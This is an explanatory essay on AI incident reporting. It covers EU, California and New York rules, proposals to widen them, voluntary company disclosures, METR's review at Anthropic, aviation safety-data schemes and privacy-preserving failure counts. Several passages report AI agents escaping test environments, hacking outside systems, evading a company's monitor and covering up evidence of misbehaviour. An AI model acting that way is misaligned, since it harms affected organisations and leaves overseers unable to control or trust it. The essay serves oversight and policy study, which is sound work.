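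The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report has to cover the timeline, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. It doesn't have to state how much people had used the model, so even a complete set of reports wouldn't provide a failure rate.

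The code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also asks developers to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the information may otherwise be lost or overwritten before they notice an incident. Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets, requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential.

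The Office can also request information itself. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In principle, it could ask for failure counts and the number of conversations they were drawn from, though the public might never see the answers.

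### California, New York and the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
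- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California gives developers 15 days to report such an incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

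New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the laws' definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that this definition is essentially the same as California's, and that no case so far of an AI agent escaping its test environment has clearly met it.

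Even a serious escape of this kind may not qualify as a reportable incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had gained internet access, exploited security flaws and reached limited private data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has described this as its most severe incident of the kind, yet California said that the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires evidence of greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all of them, even if a similar one might cause harm later. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California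 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The EU's threshold is less clear. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and the Office found the report insufficient and began to investigate. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably didn't cover the breach. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. In a separate security incident, RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). As long as companies and regulators can disagree about which incidents must be reported, a low number of reports is weak evidence that few incidents occurred.

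### Proposals to widen the duty to report

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI proposed seven changes to the US state and EU rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses
- include incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
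- make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons

One reason to include near misses is that they give a regulator more data. Suppose one in 50 unauthorised actions by an AI agent causes serious harm. Out of 100 such actions, a regulator that hears only about serious harm would see two. If it saw all 100, it could start to compare causes and notice a trend. But near misses are harder to define and easier to overlook, so the number of reports would depend heavily on how closely each company monitors its agents.

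Under GovAI's seven proposals, regulators would learn much more about how failures happen. They could estimate failure rates only if the data that developers must preserve included the total number of agent runs, along with the versions and tools involved. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could supersede these efforts because it would override the states' incident-reporting rules, according to *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*.

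Reports from large developers also can't cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developers have no logs of that use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang argue for incident reporting that is independent of the largest companies.

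### Disclosure that companies choose

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report these escapes, so the public often depends on what companies volunteer. When OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026, it also set deadlines for future disclosures. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the company's safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled when they think the company should disclose an incident.

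These deadlines are stricter than California's in some respects, since they lead to publication and don't require anyone to have been hurt. But the slow track is mainly for complex cases involving other organisations, where outsiders most need prompt warning. OpenAI can also delay publishing details for security or legal reasons. Outsiders can't check whether it put a case on the right track or left one out.

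Companies may otherwise take a month or more to disclose a failure, as earlier cases show. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

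Voluntary disclosure can still reveal failures that outsiders would probably have missed. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself had told the government about them. The White House then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process.

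If an incident affects another organisation, that organisation may disclose it too, which gives outsiders a rough check on the developer. For example, if ten companies publicly report break-ins by a developer's agents, and the developer had already disclosed seven of them, it may be disclosing about 70% of such cases. The real share could be quite different, because break-ins that victims notice are also easier for the developer to notice. This check doesn't work for failures inside a training run, because no other organisation is affected.

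### What METR could see at Anthropic

A reviewer with access to a company's internal records can look for what the company hasn't disclosed. The best recent example is about the speed of AI research, not failure rates, but it shows what such a reviewer can learn and how little of the evidence may become public.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

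METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers advance faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing information.

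Readers can check only part of the argument because some of the evidence is redacted. The published evidence includes scores on an index of benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to imply that the redacted evidence supports the argument more strongly. He may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody outside the two organisations can judge which is correct.

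The access let METR correct a public statement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from data in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This published disagreement shows that METR was not merely repeating the company's view.

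Redactions don't always damage a review this much. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. In the 2026 case, a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, and White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the material.

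A review of failure rates might need fewer redactions, because the number of wrong answers in a random sample would help a competitor much less than details of how Anthropic trains its models. The reviewer would have to draw the sample, since a company that chose the conversations could leave out the bad ones. If the reviewer read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no serious failures, the estimated upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.1% under the 3/n rule. The reviewer could publish that result without quoting any users.

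Reviewers can also test how many failures a company's records miss. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. If agents can evade a monitor, they may have misbehaved more often than it recorded.

### How aviation collects and protects safety data

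Aviation has two kinds of confidential scheme, one based on people's reports and the other on automatic recordings. In the US, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes details that could identify people and returns the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of filing.

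The FAA waives the penalty if a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* notes that this protection excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. The reporting system has received over a million reports without ever revealing a reporter's identity. These reports can reveal problems such as a confusing runway sign or a badly designed switch, but not how often pilots make a given mistake, because nobody knows what share of the pilots who make it file a report.

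Flight-data programmes can show how often problems occur. Participating airlines download recordings of ordinary flights, which include speed, altitude, engine settings and control positions. Software searches the recordings for events such as a landing approach that was too fast, including events that no pilot reported. Because the recordings also cover flights on which nothing went wrong, the airline can calculate the rate of events per flight.

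Since 2007, dozens of airlines have also pooled flight recordings and staff reports in a national programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit, holds the data. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable approaches, for example, with the combined rate, but it can't look up a particular competitor's.

US rules prevent the FAA from using data from an approved flight-data programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. They also protect voluntarily submitted information from public disclosure. So the public gets safer flights and some general findings, but passengers can't use the data to choose the safest airline. A similar scheme for AI might help developers prevent failures without giving customers the data to compare chatbots' reliability.

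### Whether a few AI developers could do the same

Several proposals would copy parts of the aviation model. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that companies report AI incidents to an independent body and that an investigative board look for the causes of significant ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory reporting can work alongside voluntary channels. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls for timely warnings to the people who can act on them.

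Pooling hides each developer's failure rate less well when there are only a few contributors, because each can subtract its own figures from the total. Suppose three developers each submit 10 million conversations, and the combined failure rate is 1.0%. Developer A, whose own rate is 0.4%, can work out that the other two average 1.3%. If A then learns that B's rate is 0.8%, it can work out that C's is 1.8%. With 40 contributors of equal size, A would learn only that the other 39 average about 1.02%.

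Airlines also have more in common than AI developers do. They fly many of the same aircraft, so a faulty sensor that one airline finds may be on another's planes, and they can agree on what counts as a hard landing. AI developers train different models and define failures differently. Companies that use AI may therefore be better candidates for a pool than companies that develop it. A hundred phone companies and banks might run the same model behind their customer service agents. With that many members, the pool would conceal each company's figures, and all of them would want to know if an update had made the model worse.

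Immunity from punishment is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. An AI developer that faces no penalty for an incident gains little from immunity. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests combining protection from liability with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and using independent auditors to help detect it. Such protection may make it harder for people harmed by a product to win compensation. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court but let victims sue using other evidence.

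SAFE, a proposed incident-reporting scheme for AI agents backed by over 120 organisations, would give companies that report incidents less protection than aviation's scheme does. It lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve after an incident, including prompts, tool calls and human approvals. But TinyFish points out that reports would go to the alliance behind it, and that companies would get no formal protection from enforcement. SAFE was still a draft for comment in August 2026, so it is unclear whether companies would report much to it.

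### Publishing rates and forecasts

A developer could publish a failure rate without a new institution. The developer would need to report the amount of use the rate is based on, the grader's error rates, the model version covered and the traffic left out.

Such totals reveal little about individual users unless the company publishes overlapping tables. If one table gives the number of failures involving medical questions for a whole town and another gives the number for everyone except one family, a reader can subtract to find that family's number. Companies can avoid this by setting a minimum group size and checking new tables against old ones.

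A company could manipulate a published failure rate more easily than an outsider could trace it back to a user. Suppose a chatbot fails in 500 of 100,000 billing conversations, a rate of 0.5%. If the company also counts 100,000 conversations in which people only said hello, the rate halves. The company could also lower the rate by narrowing the definition of failure. Fixing the definition in advance and reporting each type of task separately would prevent the simplest tricks, but outsiders would still have to trust the counts.

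Publishing forecasts makes it harder for a company to change its account after seeing the results. OpenAI publicly registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 before comparing them with the results. Other developers could publish expected failure rates before each release and the measured rates a month later. These totals would reveal little about individual users, although producing the forecast may mean replaying users' conversations inside the company.

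A developer could still cheat by registering many forecasts and advertising only the accurate ones. If it made 20, each with a 30% chance of being close by luck, about six would succeed. Outsiders can prevent this by choosing the failure categories and insisting that the developer publish every result, but they can't stop it from using the same lenient grader for both figures.

### Questions run on private logs

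Outsiders could learn more if they were able to put their own questions to a company's logs. The data would stay on the company's computers, and the work would go roughly like this:

1. The company describes what its logs contain and provides invented sample records.
2. A researcher writes a program, for example to count conversations in which the chatbot promised a refund that the payments database doesn't show, and tests it on the samples.
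3. The company or a neutral party checks that the program returns only totals.
4. The program runs on the real logs, and the researcher receives the totals.

Even totals can reveal something about one person if a researcher asks enough questions. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each answer. For a count of conversations, a standard method adds noise that is within

3 / ε

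of zero 95% of the time, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any particular answer by at most about 10%.

If a million conversations contain 375 serious failures, the noise at that setting would usually be no more than 30, so the researcher would usually get an answer between 345 and 405. That is precise enough for most purposes, but if there were only five failures, the noise would hide them. The noise also has to grow with the number of conversations per person. To protect someone who might have had 20, the company would need noise of up to 600, which is more than the number of failures. It could instead include only one conversation from each user, though this would give less weight to the heaviest users.

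The protection also weakens with each question. After 100 questions at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is 10, which guarantees almost no privacy. The company therefore has to limit the number of questions, and it could use that limit as an excuse to refuse questions that might embarrass it. A neutral party should decide which questions to allow.

A dishonest company might also remove bad conversations before the program runs. A company could make later edits detectable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that no longer matches the logs if anyone changes them. The fingerprint can't show whether the logs were complete when it was made, so reviewers could also pose as ordinary customers, hold 300 conversations and check that every one appears in the logs. If all 300 appear and the company couldn't recognise the reviewers, the reviewers can be 95% confident that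 fewer than 1% of conversations are missing.

The same method measures how likely a failure is to be recorded. Suppose reviewers have 100 conversations known to contain a wrong answer from the chatbot, and the company's failure count includes only 40 of them. If those failures were typical, the true failure rate would be two and a half times the published one. For AI agents, the logs need protection from tampering by the agents as well as by the company. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security.

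### Newer public datasets

WildChat's conversations are getting old, but newer public sources partly make up for this. Since 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, which shows how people's use of Claude divides among different kinds of work but doesn't include the conversations. Outsiders can use this part of the operational profile to reweight their own test results, although they have to trust how Anthropic sorts the conversations.

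Privacy risks are low for such totals but higher for datasets of whole conversations. ShareChat, a 2025 dataset, contains over 140,000 conversations that people made public through links on five chat services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Those users agreed to let others open a link, but many probably didn't expect researchers to collect and keep the text. Removing names helps, but a person's job, town and illness may still identify them.

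ShareChat includes recent models' replies, so researchers can grade them without running the models again. They can't use it to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use, because people tend to share conversations that are unusually good, funny or bad. Anyone could also distort such a collection by posting hundreds of staged failures by a competitor's chatbot. A developer could train its next model on the public conversations so that it did well on them without improving elsewhere. Researchers could detect some of this training by keeping part of each new collection private and checking whether the model does worse on that part.
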